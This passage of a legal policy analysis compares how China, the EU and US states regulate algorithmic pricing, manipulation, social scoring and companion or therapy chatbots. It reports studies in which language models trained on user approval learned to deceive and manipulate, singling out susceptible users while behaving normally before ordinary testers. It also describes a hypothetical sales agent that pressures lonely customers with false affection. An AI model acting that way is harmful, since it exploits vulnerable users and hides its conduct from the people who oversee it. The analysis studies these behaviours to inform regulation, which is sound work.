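The provisions cover both ranking and generative algorithms, so they still apply to feeds that large language models rank or write. An app that wrote an endless soap opera for each user could break the ban on inducing addiction, just as a video feed could. But the CAC wrote separate rules for emotional dependence on chatbots.

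Some of the more detailed duties fit less well. Article 17 gives users the right to choose or delete the tags that a platform uses to target them. A language model may instead describe a user in a paragraph or as a long string of numbers, and then there may be no tag to delete. The right to switch recommendations off does not depend on tags.

Shopping assistants raise a harder question because they can learn what someone would pay without guessing. Suppose a woman tells a travel app's assistant that she can spend up to 3,000 yuan on a hotel in Sanya. The app breaks the 2026 pricing rules, which specifically mention willingness to pay, if it secretly raises the price of a 2,700-yuan room because of her budget, but probably not if it shows her only rooms that cost just under 3,000 yuan.

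A customer might instead use an independent AI agent to visit the booking site for her. The site could put a notice about personalised prices in data that only the agent reads, and it is unclear whether she would then "know" about the price difference. The 2022 provisions are also written for services that provide information to users. An agent's maker could argue that booking a room is not providing information, though the provisions' reference to decision-making algorithms would help regulators. No published case seems to have tested any of this. Agents might also make the old ban easier to enforce, because several customers' agents could request the same room at the same moment and compare the quotes.

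### Whether broad wording helps

The four agencies that enforce the provisions can also interpret them, and they have not had to amend the text since 2022. When they wanted platforms to stop showing customers different list prices, they put the requirement in a checklist and gave companies about five weeks to inspect themselves. They could similarly declare at any time that it is unreasonable to give customers unequal coupons or steer them to expensive hotels.

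Because of that flexibility, companies cannot tell in advance which discounts are lawful, and customers cannot tell whether they have been wronged. Jiang Han of the Pangoal Institution, a Chinese think tank, welcomed the pricing rules because clear limits reduce the business risk that comes from vague policy (Huanqiu's report on the pricing rules (2025)). In a commentary quoted by Sixth Tone, the news outlet Tide News asked for still clearer criteria to separate illegal price discrimination from ordinary promotions.

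The record on prices favours using both kinds of rule. The broad ban did little by itself, since reporters were still finding different prices almost two years after it took effect. The checklist and the 2026 rules gave inspectors something definite to look for, but platforms could also see which forms of discrimination they did not cover. The broad ban is most useful against those forms, if regulators are willing to use it. So far they have mostly relied on campaigns, and a company that makes a promise during a three-month campaign can expect less scrutiny afterwards.

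## Manipulation and social scoring in the EU and Texas

China forbids recommendation models that lead users to addiction, and officials decide when that has happened. The EU's ban on manipulation also depends partly on what an AI system does to people. Texas lawmakers began with almost the same wording as the EU, then replaced it with bans that depend on what a company intended its system to do. The choice between effect and intent matters more now that companies train chatbots on results such as sales or time spent chatting, because a chatbot trained that way can learn to manipulate people even if nobody at the company intended it.

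### What counts as manipulation in the EU

Under point (a) of Article 5, a regulator must show that a system used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, that the technique distorted someone's behaviour or was meant to, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely to follow. There must also be a plausible causal link between all three.

Among manipulative techniques, the 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act covered only subliminal ones, such as pictures that flash past too quickly for a viewer to notice. It would not have covered a chatbot that flatters someone for an hour, because the user can read every word. The final text adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The European Commission's guidelines give examples such as background sound that makes users anxious, messages built around one person's weaknesses, and a cloned voice used to impersonate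 a relative. The ban can apply even if a person notices the pressure, as long as they cannot resist it.

The Commission interprets the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques as also covering systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A model may learn such techniques from examples in its training data, or from training that rewards answers people rate highly. The ban does not apply if the manipulation is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken suitable precautions. A chatbot that invents a fact by mistake does not usually break the ban either, provided that the company has warned users and added safeguards, and does not offer the chatbot for sensitive matters such as health or elections.

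To distort behaviour, the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission borrows this test from EU consumer law. A regulator normally considers how an average member of the targeted group would react, and needs to show only that the technique could change that person's decision. If the system tailors its messages closely to each user, the regulator may examine one user's case instead.

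Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission's examples of banned systems include a wellness chatbot that pushes users to exercise without rest or water, which could foreseeably give some of them a heart attack. By contrast, a therapy chatbot may use subliminal techniques to help smokers quit, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit to their health outweighs it.

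Point (b) requires an exploited vulnerability instead of a technique. The vulnerability must come from the person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The regulator does not have to find a hidden technique or show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. An AI toy that rewards a child for climbing ever higher furniture would break this ban, as would an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with predatory loans. Migration status and even temporary unemployment can count as a specific situation. Loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely, though the Commission adds that exploiting it may break point (a). Both points protect only people whose own behaviour the system distorts, so sexual deepfakes fell outside them.

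### Social scoring in the EU

Point (c) names no technique at all, beyond the general requirement of an AI system. It forbids evaluating or classifying people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to either of two kinds of ill-treatment:

- **Unrelated context:** people suffer in one part of life because of data from another.
- **Disproportion:** the treatment is unjustified, or too severe for what the person did.

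A life insurer breaks the EU's ban on social scoring if it raises a customer's premium because of unrelated spending data it got from her bank. A city breaks it by withdrawing benefits from residents whom its software rates as less trustworthy because they returned library books late or did too little volunteering. A car insurer, however, may charge a driver more if a device in the car shows that he speeds, provided the increase is proportionate. Several of the Commission's examples of banned practices resemble real cases, including the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated families as fraudsters and drove many into debt.

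The EU's ban on social scoring covers companies as well as public authorities. The Commission interprets a score to include a number, a ranking or a label, even if another organisation produced it. The AI output must play a sufficiently important role in the decision, but it need not be the only reason. A city that replaced its points system with a language model that read residents' files and marked some of them "less trustworthy" would therefore still break the ban.

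Language models also make this kind of scoring much easier. An authority once had to link several databases to find out how someone behaved in different parts of her life. A recruiter can now ask an AI agent to read a candidate's public posts and write a paragraph on her character. The paragraph is not obviously a score, but the Commission's list of forms a score can take is not exhaustive, and the Act refers to evaluation as well as classification. If the recruiter rejected her because of her remarks about a neighbour, the ban would probably apply.

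Because the ban is so broad, a regulator has to judge which contexts are related and which consequences are fair. The Commission would allow authorities to use data on how people behaved in a refugee camp to decide where to resettle them, because it considers the data relevant. Others might think the ban should stop exactly this kind of reuse. When an authority checks a system, the Commission expects the companies and public bodies involved to show that the scoring is legitimate, which shifts some of the difficulty from the regulator to them.

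### How Texas changed its bill

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican member of the Texas House, filed *H.B. No. 1709* in December 2024. According to GovTech, an earlier draft had included more of the EU's bans, such as the one on emotion recognition. The filed bill still copied the EU's manipulation ban almost word for word, including the phrase "with the objective or the effect". It also imposed heavy duties on companies that develop or use high-risk AI, and Fortune (2025) reported that a "furious battle" was brewing over it. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *HB 1709* (2024) lists no action after the filing.

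Capriglione introduced a replacement, HB 149, in March 2025. Governor Greg Abbott signed the final version on 22 June, according to *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

| Version | Manipulation | Social scoring | Time to fix a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 1709, December 2024 | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that aim to distort behaviour or have that effect, with significant harm | Nobody may use AI to give people a social score | 30 days |
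| HB 149 as introduced, March 2025 | Intentional incitement to self-harm, violence or crime; intentional deceptive trade practices | Banned for government, if the score leads to ill-treatment out of context, disproportionate ill-treatment and a violation of rights, all together | 60 days |
| HB 149 as enacted, June 2025 | Intentional incitement or encouragement to self-harm, violence or crime | Banned for government, if the score may lead to any one of these | 60 days |

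The Texas Legislature's enacted *H.B. No. 149* prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. The Texas law is in one respect wider than the EU's ban, because it does not require anyone to suffer harm. A group that released a chatbot designed to recruit people for assaults would break the Texas law even if every user ignored it. But the law does not cover financial or emotional manipulation, however severe.

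As introduced, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* covered some financial manipulation by providing that an AI system "shall not intentionally use Deceptive Trade Practices". It was unclear whether the intent had to be the company's or the software's. Legislators removed the sentence, perhaps because Texas already had a general law against deceptive trade practices.

Legislators also dropped overreaching parts of the first bill. HB 1709 would have banned any AI system meant to produce a social score "or similar categorical estimation", regardless of how anyone used the score. Read literally, it could have covered an airline that used AI to sort passengers into loyalty tiers. The enacted ban covers only scoring that could lead to ill-treatment or a violation of rights, and it applies only to state and local government, excluding public universities and hospital districts. A Texas landlord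 may therefore reject tenants because of an AI score based on their social media habits if no other law forbids it, but doing so in France would probably be illegal.

Intent matters less in the scoring ban than in the manipulation ban. For the scoring ban to apply, a government body must intend to calculate a score, but it does not have to intend the ill-treatment. An agency that buys scoring software plainly intends to calculate scores.

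### Discrimination and unequal results

The Texas act also forbids developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected group, such as women or people of a particular race. Under the act, a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, is not enough by itself to prove that intent.

For example, an employer's screening software might put forward 50 of every 100 men who apply and 30 of every 100 equally qualified women. The attorney general could use those figures as evidence, but would need something more, such as a manager's email asking for fewer women. If the manager saw the figures and kept using the software, the employer could argue that it accepted the disparity without wanting it. American courts often treat accepting a result and wanting it as different states of mind.

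Knowledge counts for more under the European Commission's guidelines than in Texas, where knowing about a system's effect at most helps to prove the required intent. The guidelines say that a system that disadvantages poor people because of biased training data does not automatically exploit their vulnerability under point (b). But a company does exploit it if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and that significant harm is reasonably likely, and does not correct the system.

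The Texas ban on discrimination adds little to existing civil rights law, because it covers only discrimination that another state or federal law already forbids. Insurers are exempt if they are subject to their industry's rules on unfair discrimination. Federally insured banks count as complying if they follow banking law.

### Sixty days to fix a violation

Only the attorney general, not people who suffer harm, can sue under the Texas act. The office must first send the company a written notice and wait 60 days. If the company corrects the violation in that time, documents how it did so, and makes any policy changes needed to prevent a repeat, the attorney general cannot sue.

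A company can correct a biased setting or a badly worded instruction, but it cannot undo a suicide that its chatbot encouraged. The Texas act sets a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that cannot be cured, and $10,000 to $12,000 for each one that the company could have cured but did not. Even for an incurable violation, the attorney general must wait 60 days before going to court, including to ask for an order to stop.

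The act also protects a defendant if someone else used its system in a prohibited way, or if the defendant discovered the violation through its own testing. The March version limited the second defence to companies that had also cured the violation, but the final text omits that condition. The defence encourages companies to look for problems, but read literally, it also protects a company that finds a problem and doesn't fix it.

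*Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) describes a law that bans only a few intentional harms but expands the state's power to investigate. After a single complaint through its website, the attorney general's office can demand a description of a system's purpose, training data, known limitations and safeguards. The act also overrides local rules "regarding the use of artificial intelligence systems", which seem to include Austin's 2020 resolution on facial recognition.

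The attorney general does not appear to have sued anyone under the act so far. On 23 October 2026 the office sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harms much like those the manipulation ban covers. It alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and helped mass shooters (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). It asked the court to make OpenAI block minors from ChatGPT and get an outside evaluator's approval for new models. But the state sued under consumer protection laws (Kite, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*).

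The choice of consumer law over the manipulation ban is easy to understand. The state can argue that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, whereas the ban would require it to prove that OpenAI deployed ChatGPT with the aim of encouraging suicide or violence, which hardly anyone believes.

Giving one official the sole power to enforce a ban has risks. Ken Paxton, the attorney general who sued OpenAI, was running for the US Senate with large donations from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI. Klibanoff notes that Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok's sexual deepfakes. Enforcement may change, since Texans have elected a new attorney general who has promised more regulation of industry and stronger consumer protection, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*.

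### How well chatbots persuade

While Texas was revising its bill, researchers were measuring how well chatbots change people's minds. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. In some debates the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the debate topic before and after. GPT-4 with the personal facts was more persuasive than human opponents in 64 per cent of the comparisons where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts it did about as well as a person.

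*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion with real money at stake. About 1,240 Americans took a quiz that offered a bonus for correct answers. Some chatted during the quiz with a persuader who tried to steer them to a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The persuader was either a person with a bonus at stake or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers chose the answer the model was pushing 67.5 per cent of the time, against 59.9 per cent for human persuaders. The model was also better than people at talking them into wrong answers, which cost them money.

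In the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested what makes a model persuasive, using 19 models, nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51 per cent, and better instructions by as much as 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. This finding conflicts with the result of the GPT-4 debates but rests on a far larger sample. The most effective methods made the models pack more factual claims into the conversation, but also made those claims less accurate.

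This finding matters for the EU's wording because a model that persuades people with many confident, partly false claims uses nothing subliminal but may well use a deceptive technique. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to reason and emotion but must be open about its aims and give accurate information.

None of these experiments involved a sales agent, and none measured significant harm. They also used models from 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what current ones can do.

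Manipulation can also arise without instructions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, presented in 2025, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to say whatever won approval, and in one therapy conversation a model encouraged a former addict to take methamphetamine. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else. An inspector who tried the system as an ordinary customer would have noticed nothing wrong. Real users may be harder to read than simulated ones, but companies have far more conversations to learn from.

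### A sales agent and its lonely customers

Suppose a company sells online courses through a chat agent. It trains the agent to increase revenue and gives it no instructions about loneliness. After some months, the agent begins to single out customers who write late at night and never mention friends or family. It asks about their day, says it looks forward to their messages, and hints that the conversations will end unless they buy the next course. The managers see only that sales have risen.

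Point (b) does not list loneliness as a vulnerability, though it may cover some of these customers for another reason, such as a disability. Point (a) fits much better, because the false affection and the hint of abandonment look like manipulative techniques, and on the Commission's reading nobody has to have intended them. The company would struggle to argue that the behaviour was incidental, because training rewarded the agent every time the pressure produced a sale. It would be in a better position if it had tested for such behaviour and limited it.

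The remaining obstacle to prohibiting the scheme under Article 5 is the harm requirement. If 50,000 customers each lose €40 on a course they did not want, the company takes in €2 million. The Commission allows regulators to consider how many people a practice affects, but it also requires the effect on each person to be significant, and a €40 loss may not be. The most profitable version of the scheme may therefore be lawful.

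| What happens | Article 5 | Texas act |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of lonely customers each buy a €40 course | Probably not banned, because each loss is small | Not banned |
| The agent presses one lonely customer into spending €20,000 of savings | Probably banned under (a) | Not banned |
| The agent exploits a customer's dementia to sell €5,000 of courses | Probably banned under (b) | Not banned |
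| The agent learns that despair keeps people talking, and encourages a customer to harm himself | Probably banned under (a) | Banned only if the company intended it |
| The company instructs the agent to encourage self-harm | Banned under (a) | Banned |

In the fourth case, the state could argue that the company formed the necessary intent when its staff read the transcripts and left the agent running. The company would answer that it aimed to sell courses, and that it knew about the encouragement but did not intend it. No court has ruled on how the Texas wording applies to such a company.

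Looking for intent in the software would not solve the problem. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* that an AI agent's behaviour is not reliable evidence of the mental states that the same behaviour would indicate in a person. They take no position on whether agents have inner states. If they are right, a court applying a rule that depended on an agent's purposes could observe that the agent pressed lonely customers, but could not reliably infer that the agent meant to exploit them.

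An intent requirement has advantages. A company usually knows what it is trying to do, so it can tell in advance whether it is breaking the law. The developer of a general chatbot cannot foresee every conversation with millions of users, some of whom deliberately try to get harmful answers. Punishing only those who intend harm makes companies less likely to block frank discussion of suicide or crime, which novelists, nurses and worried parents may need. An intent requirement may also make the law easier to defend against free-speech challenges in the United States.

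The Texas ban will always have some use, because people will always be able to build AI systems for harmful purposes. But when companies train models on outcomes instead of writing out what to say, more of the manipulation will occur without anyone planning it. The ban will then cover a shrinking share of the harm, even though its meaning stays clear.

### Proving harm and cause

The weakness of the EU's approach is that a regulator has to prove much more about what happened. In its May 2026 review of Article 5, the European Commission considered that several practices that worried governments and the public may already be illegal under points (a) and (b).

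One member state asked whether self-help therapy chatbots that are not medical devices should count as high-risk. The Commission replied that the most harmful of them may fall under the two bans, and decided to monitor the rest. China and several US states have instead written separate laws for companion chatbots. The Commission also said that the most harmful dark patterns (designs that trick or trap users) and addictive design may fall under the bans. It thought the bans might also cover AI systems meant for scams, such as one that imitates a family member's voice, but only where there is significant financial harm and a plausible causal link to the system. It plans to watch how national authorities interpret that threshold.

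These are opinions about what the bans could cover, and the Commission noted the lack of practical experience. A company accused of manipulation can contest both the harm and its cause. If 4 in every 100 lonely customers would buy a course anyway, and 7 buy it when the agent presses them, the agent caused 3 of the 7 purchases. Nobody can tell which 3, so the customer who lost €20,000 may have been one of the 4 who would have bought it anyway.

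Psychological harm is even harder to prove because it builds up slowly and, as the Commission accepts, is difficult to measure. The Commission also excludes harm from outside causes that the company could not reasonably have foreseen. If a lonely customer becomes depressed, the company will say that he was unhappy before he met the agent. The regulator's best reply is that the agent selected him because he was lonely, so the company should have foreseen that its customers would include people at risk.

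The wording makes the regulator's task somewhat easier. The regulator can act before harm occurs if harm is reasonably likely, and it may consider how the system would affect a typical customer in the targeted group. Statistics like the 4 and the 7 could therefore be enough to show distortion, if the regulator can get them. Companies often test sales methods by comparing randomly chosen groups of customers, much as the persuasion researchers did, so they may hold the best evidence against themselves. A violation would be harder to prove if the company never ran such a test or deleted the results.

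A regulator who cannot prove significant harm can still use consumer law. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices forbids misleading and aggressive sales methods without requiring significant harm, so it could apply to the company that took €40 from each of 50,000 people. Texas used its own consumer laws when it sued OpenAI. In both places the older law suits ordinary cases better than the new ban does, but it lacks the EU ban's larger fines and does not plainly state that such systems should not exist.

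Lawmakers could also base a ban on knowledge, a middle option between intent and effect, by forbidding a company to keep running a system once it knows, or has been told, that the system is manipulating people into harm. The Commission's guidance on discrimination already comes close to this. Such a rule would cover the sales agent from the day someone at the company read the transcripts, without punishing developers for conversations they could not foresee. But it would give a careless company a reason not to read the transcripts, unless the law required it to.

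## Companion and therapy chatbots in China and US states

Chinese and American lawmakers have written separate rules for chatbots that act as companions or therapists, while the EU for now relies mainly on its general ban on harmful manipulation. Companion apps existed when the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, but language models have since made them good enough for many people to treat a chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist. Some of the new laws ban AI from acting in certain roles, such as therapist. Others apply or not depending on what a company calls its product, how old the user is, or how the chatbot behaves.

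### Use, harm and lawsuits

A JAMA study published in June 2026 found that nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and that 91.7 per cent of them found it helpful. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* (2026) cites the study alongside a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, about a fifth of whom preferred chatting only with AI to talking to people. Much of the use is romantic or sexual. The product manager of Glow, a companion app from the Chinese developer MiniMax, said 80 per cent of users had suggestive or explicit conversations with the characters they created. MiniMax pulled Glow from several app stores in 2023.

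The best-known evidence of harm comes from American lawsuits. Chinese policy circles follow these lawsuits closely, according to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026). The mother of a Florida teenager who killed himself sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that a chatbot character had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The companies settled. Another suit alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself. The family of Adam Raine, a California teenager, also says ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. Eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

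These cases show what chatbots have said to people in crisis, but not how often chatbots make a crisis worse. In a 2025 study, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

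### What China's measures cover

On 10 April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued interim measures on "anthropomorphic interactive services", effective 15 July. The measures apply to AI services offered to the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication and involve continuing emotional interaction. They are far more detailed than the 2022 ban on recommendation models that lead users to addiction.

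The law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026) of the full text lists emotional care, companionship and support as examples. Customer service bots, question-answering tools, work assistants and educational software are outside the measures only if they involve no continuing emotional interaction, so a company cannot avoid the measures by calling its companion chatbot a study aid.

The measures do not define how long an interaction must last to be "continuing", or what makes it emotional. While they were still in draft, Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on China's main cybersecurity standards committee, proposed a test that a system would meet by satisfying any two of three criteria: it recognises the user's emotions, its answers depend on the emotions it recognises, and it has a "structured empathetic style". Under this test, an assistant could fall outside the rules while it helps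 someone with a spreadsheet, then come under them an hour later when she tells it about her divorce. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), two Chinese legal scholars, think the final definitions still need work and would add a list of examples.

The clearest prohibition bars companies from offering anyone under 18 a virtual relative, a virtual partner or another "virtual intimate relationship", even with a parent's consent. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use other companion services. The ban plainly covers a virtual boyfriend, but it is less clear whether it covers a virtual best friend. An Xu, a 15-year-old in Shanghai, had been relying on a companion on ByteDance's chatbot Doubao for emotional support, according to Siu, Osawa and Yang in *Crackdown on AI Lovers Ignites Heartbreak in China*. If regulators do not count friendship as intimate, someone her age could still have a virtual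 friend without asking her parents.

The bans that protect adults take more judgment to apply. Companies may not psychologically manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm the users' interests. They also may not cater to a user so excessively that they cause dependence or addiction and damage the user's real relationships. Read literally, the second ban requires both the dependence and the damage, so a company could defend itself by showing that a dependent user still sees her friends.

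Several duties are easier to check:

- **Design goals:** a company may not aim to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction.
- **Reminders:** after every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind the user to watch the time. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) ties this to users who show signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's translation it applies to everyone.
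- **Exit:** when a user asks to leave, the service must stop at once and may not keep the conversation going.
- **Crises:** if a user is clearly about to harm himself, the company must step in and contact his guardian or emergency contact.

The rule on exits responds to a known sales technique, making users feel guilty for trying to leave. Xin Yanyan, who works on AI governance at Fudan University, points to foreign research in which chatbots did this (Legal Affairs Reference, *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy*, 2026).

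In China, a company must file a safety assessment with provincial regulators before it launches a companion service, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. App stores must check the filing. If a company refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious, regulators can order it to stop the service and fine it up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if someone's life or health was harmed. For a company as large as ByteDance, an order to stop a service is a much more serious penalty than the fine.

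### From draft to final text

The CAC published a draft in December 2025 that differs from the final text in several ways. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* includes a translation of the draft.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any emotional interaction with an AI that imitates a person | Only continuing emotional interaction, with named exclusions |
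| Suicide risk | A human operator must take over the conversation | The company must offer help and intervene |
| Minors | Companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | Virtual partners and relatives banned; consent needed under 14 for other services |
| Older users | No imitating their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |
| Training data | Separate consent to train on any conversation | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
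| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

Most of the changes made compliance easier. Singer and Sheehan had predicted that the CAC would soften the training rule, because Chinese developers rely heavily on users' conversations to improve their models. The draft's requirement for a human operator would have been costly, and the legal scholar Jeremy Daum had warned that a stranger suddenly joining a private conversation might make things worse. The draft also banned chatbots from imitating older users' relatives, but the final text lets an older widower talk to a chatbot modelled on his wife.

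By contrast, the rule on virtual partners for minors became stricter, changing from a standard form of parental control to an outright ban. It is also the provision least likely to become obsolete, because better models will make virtual partners more convincing but the ban will still cover them. Its weak point is age verification. Minors can register with an adult's phone number or identity card, as Just Security notes, even though China has a national identity system that American regulators lack.

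Dong and Wang argue that the measures classify vulnerable users too crudely and should take mental condition into account. Under the measures, a healthy man of 70 gets extra protection that a severely depressed woman of 30 does not.

### The withdrawals of July 2026

Tencent removed the companion feature from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. On 15 July, ByteDance ended custom characters on Doubao and Alibaba ended them on Qianwen, both with less than two weeks' notice to users. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qianwen about 166 million, though only some of them had companions. Both companies cited uncertainty about the new rules, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026).

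The measures do not ban virtual partners for adults, and they encourage companionship for the elderly, but the companies removed the feature for everyone. Fu (2026) reports in *'I still miss him'* that Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. Many Chinese users suspect that the government wants women to have children instead. The experts Fu cites point to the American suicides and to China's habit of regulating before problems spread.

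The companies' choices caused much of this apparent overreach. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate app for chatting with characters, and gave them until 15 October to move their data (Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*). Moving companions into one app lets ByteDance keep the business while reducing the risk that regulators will treat all of Doubao as a companion service. It also makes the ban for minors easier to apply. Maoxiang's minor mode leaves only four characters, three teachers and a homework helper. But a user or guardian had to turn the mode on, and the app's privacy policy said only that it "may" verify age.

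Smaller apps kept running, and several reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qianwen. Some began to require identity checks. Regulators do not appear to have announced any penalties under the measures so far. The closest case predates the measures. In June 2025, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the app Zhumengdao over suggestive content that harmed minors.

### Therapy bans in Illinois and Nevada

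Illinois enacted its ban in August 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* bars anyone from acting to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health, and sets a maximum penalty of $10,000 for each violation. Its stated purposes include protecting patients from unqualified products and protecting the jobs of the state's therapists, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025).

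The ban depends on a role, and it also restricts the people who lawfully hold that role. A licensed therapist may use AI to schedule appointments or, with the patient's consent, to transcribe sessions, but may not let it talk to patients therapeutically, make treatment decisions or "detect emotions or mental states", whether from a face or a diary.

Under Nevada's law, in force since July 2025, a company may not claim that its AI can provide professional mental health care, or offer a system specifically programmed to do work that would require a licence if a person did it. Utah's 2025 law permits therapy chatbots but requires companies to disclose that users are talking to AI, restricts advertising in the chat and limits the sale of users' data. It applies to chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy.

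### Companion laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) calls this a capability-based definition. The law mostly imposes duties on companies, such as having a protocol for users who mention suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break and must take steps against sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue.

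Oregon's 2026 law is narrower. It covers software designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. A company could remove the unprompted questions and argue that its companion no longer qualifies. Washington's definition is close to California's. Its law forbids chatbots to mimic romance with minors, or to ask them for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going (IAPP's *A view from DC*). Both laws take effect in January 2027.

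By September 2026, twelve states had companion chatbot laws, three of them already in force (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws differ even on how often a chatbot must remind people that it is not human. New York requires a reminder every three hours for all users, Nebraska only for minors, and Connecticut every three hours for adults and every hour for minors (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill.

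New York went further on 28 October 2026 with a law that bans companion chatbots from using twelve "unsafe" features with anyone under 18, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm. It takes effect on 1 January. A court could order a company to pay damages, shut down the chatbot or destroy data. Companies must check users' ages by several methods, including at least one that does not need a government document, and then delete the age data, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

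| Law | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Role: therapist | Ban |
| Nevada | Role and label: doing a therapist's work, or claiming to | Ban |
| Utah | Label: what a reasonable person would believe | Duties |
| California SB 243 | Design: able to sustain a relationship; age for some duties | Mostly duties |
| Oregon and Washington | Design; age for the strictest rules | Duties for all, bans for minors |
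| New York (October 2026) | Age and listed features | Ban |
| China | Design; age and role for virtual partners and relatives | Duties for all, ban for minors |

Whether protections for minors apply can depend on what the company knows about a user's age. In California, the company's duties begin only when it actually knows that the user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to ask. Oregon's duties also apply if the company has reason to believe the user is a minor, for instance because she mentions her homework. New York avoids this problem by requiring companies to check users' ages, but adults must then prove their age too.

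### Three products near the line

Suppose a woman in Chicago talks to a general AI assistant every night about her panic attacks, and it suggests breathing exercises and asks how the last attack went. She is using it as a therapist, but the company has never offered therapy, so the Illinois ban probably doesn't apply. California's law would more likely cover the assistant, because the assistant can meet social needs whether or not its maker intended that. Whether Oregon's law covers it would depend on whether the company designed it to simulate a relationship.

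In China such an assistant seems to fall under the measures once emotional conversations with it continue, but the large companies removed only their custom characters and did not change their assistants. If only one in 1,000 of Doubao's monthly users regularly confided in it, that would be 345,000 people, more than three times the threshold at which a companion service must file a new assessment.

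A therapy app can also change how it describes itself. Earkick, a mental health app, called its chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor" until September 2025, when it switched to "chatbot for self care", according to the Associated Press. Illinois exempts self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy", and a company could argue that this exemption covers its relabelled chatbot. The state could answer that a chatbot that responds to each user's distress is a service rather than self-help material, and that it aims to improve mental health whatever it is called. Nevada's rule should be harder to avoid by relabelling because it covers what a system is programmed to do.

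The third product is a phone company's customer service bot that remembers a lonely customer, who starts writing to it every evening. Oregon exempts software that operates solely for customer service, regardless of how well it converses. California exempts a bot "used only for" customer service, so the customer's own behaviour might take it outside the exemption. Washington withdraws the exemption if the bot sustains a relationship and is likely to provoke emotional responses, and China's test is similar. The Washington and Chinese tests cover more of the harm, but a company may not know that its bot counts as a companion until customers are already using it as one.

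### Whether the bans cut off useful help

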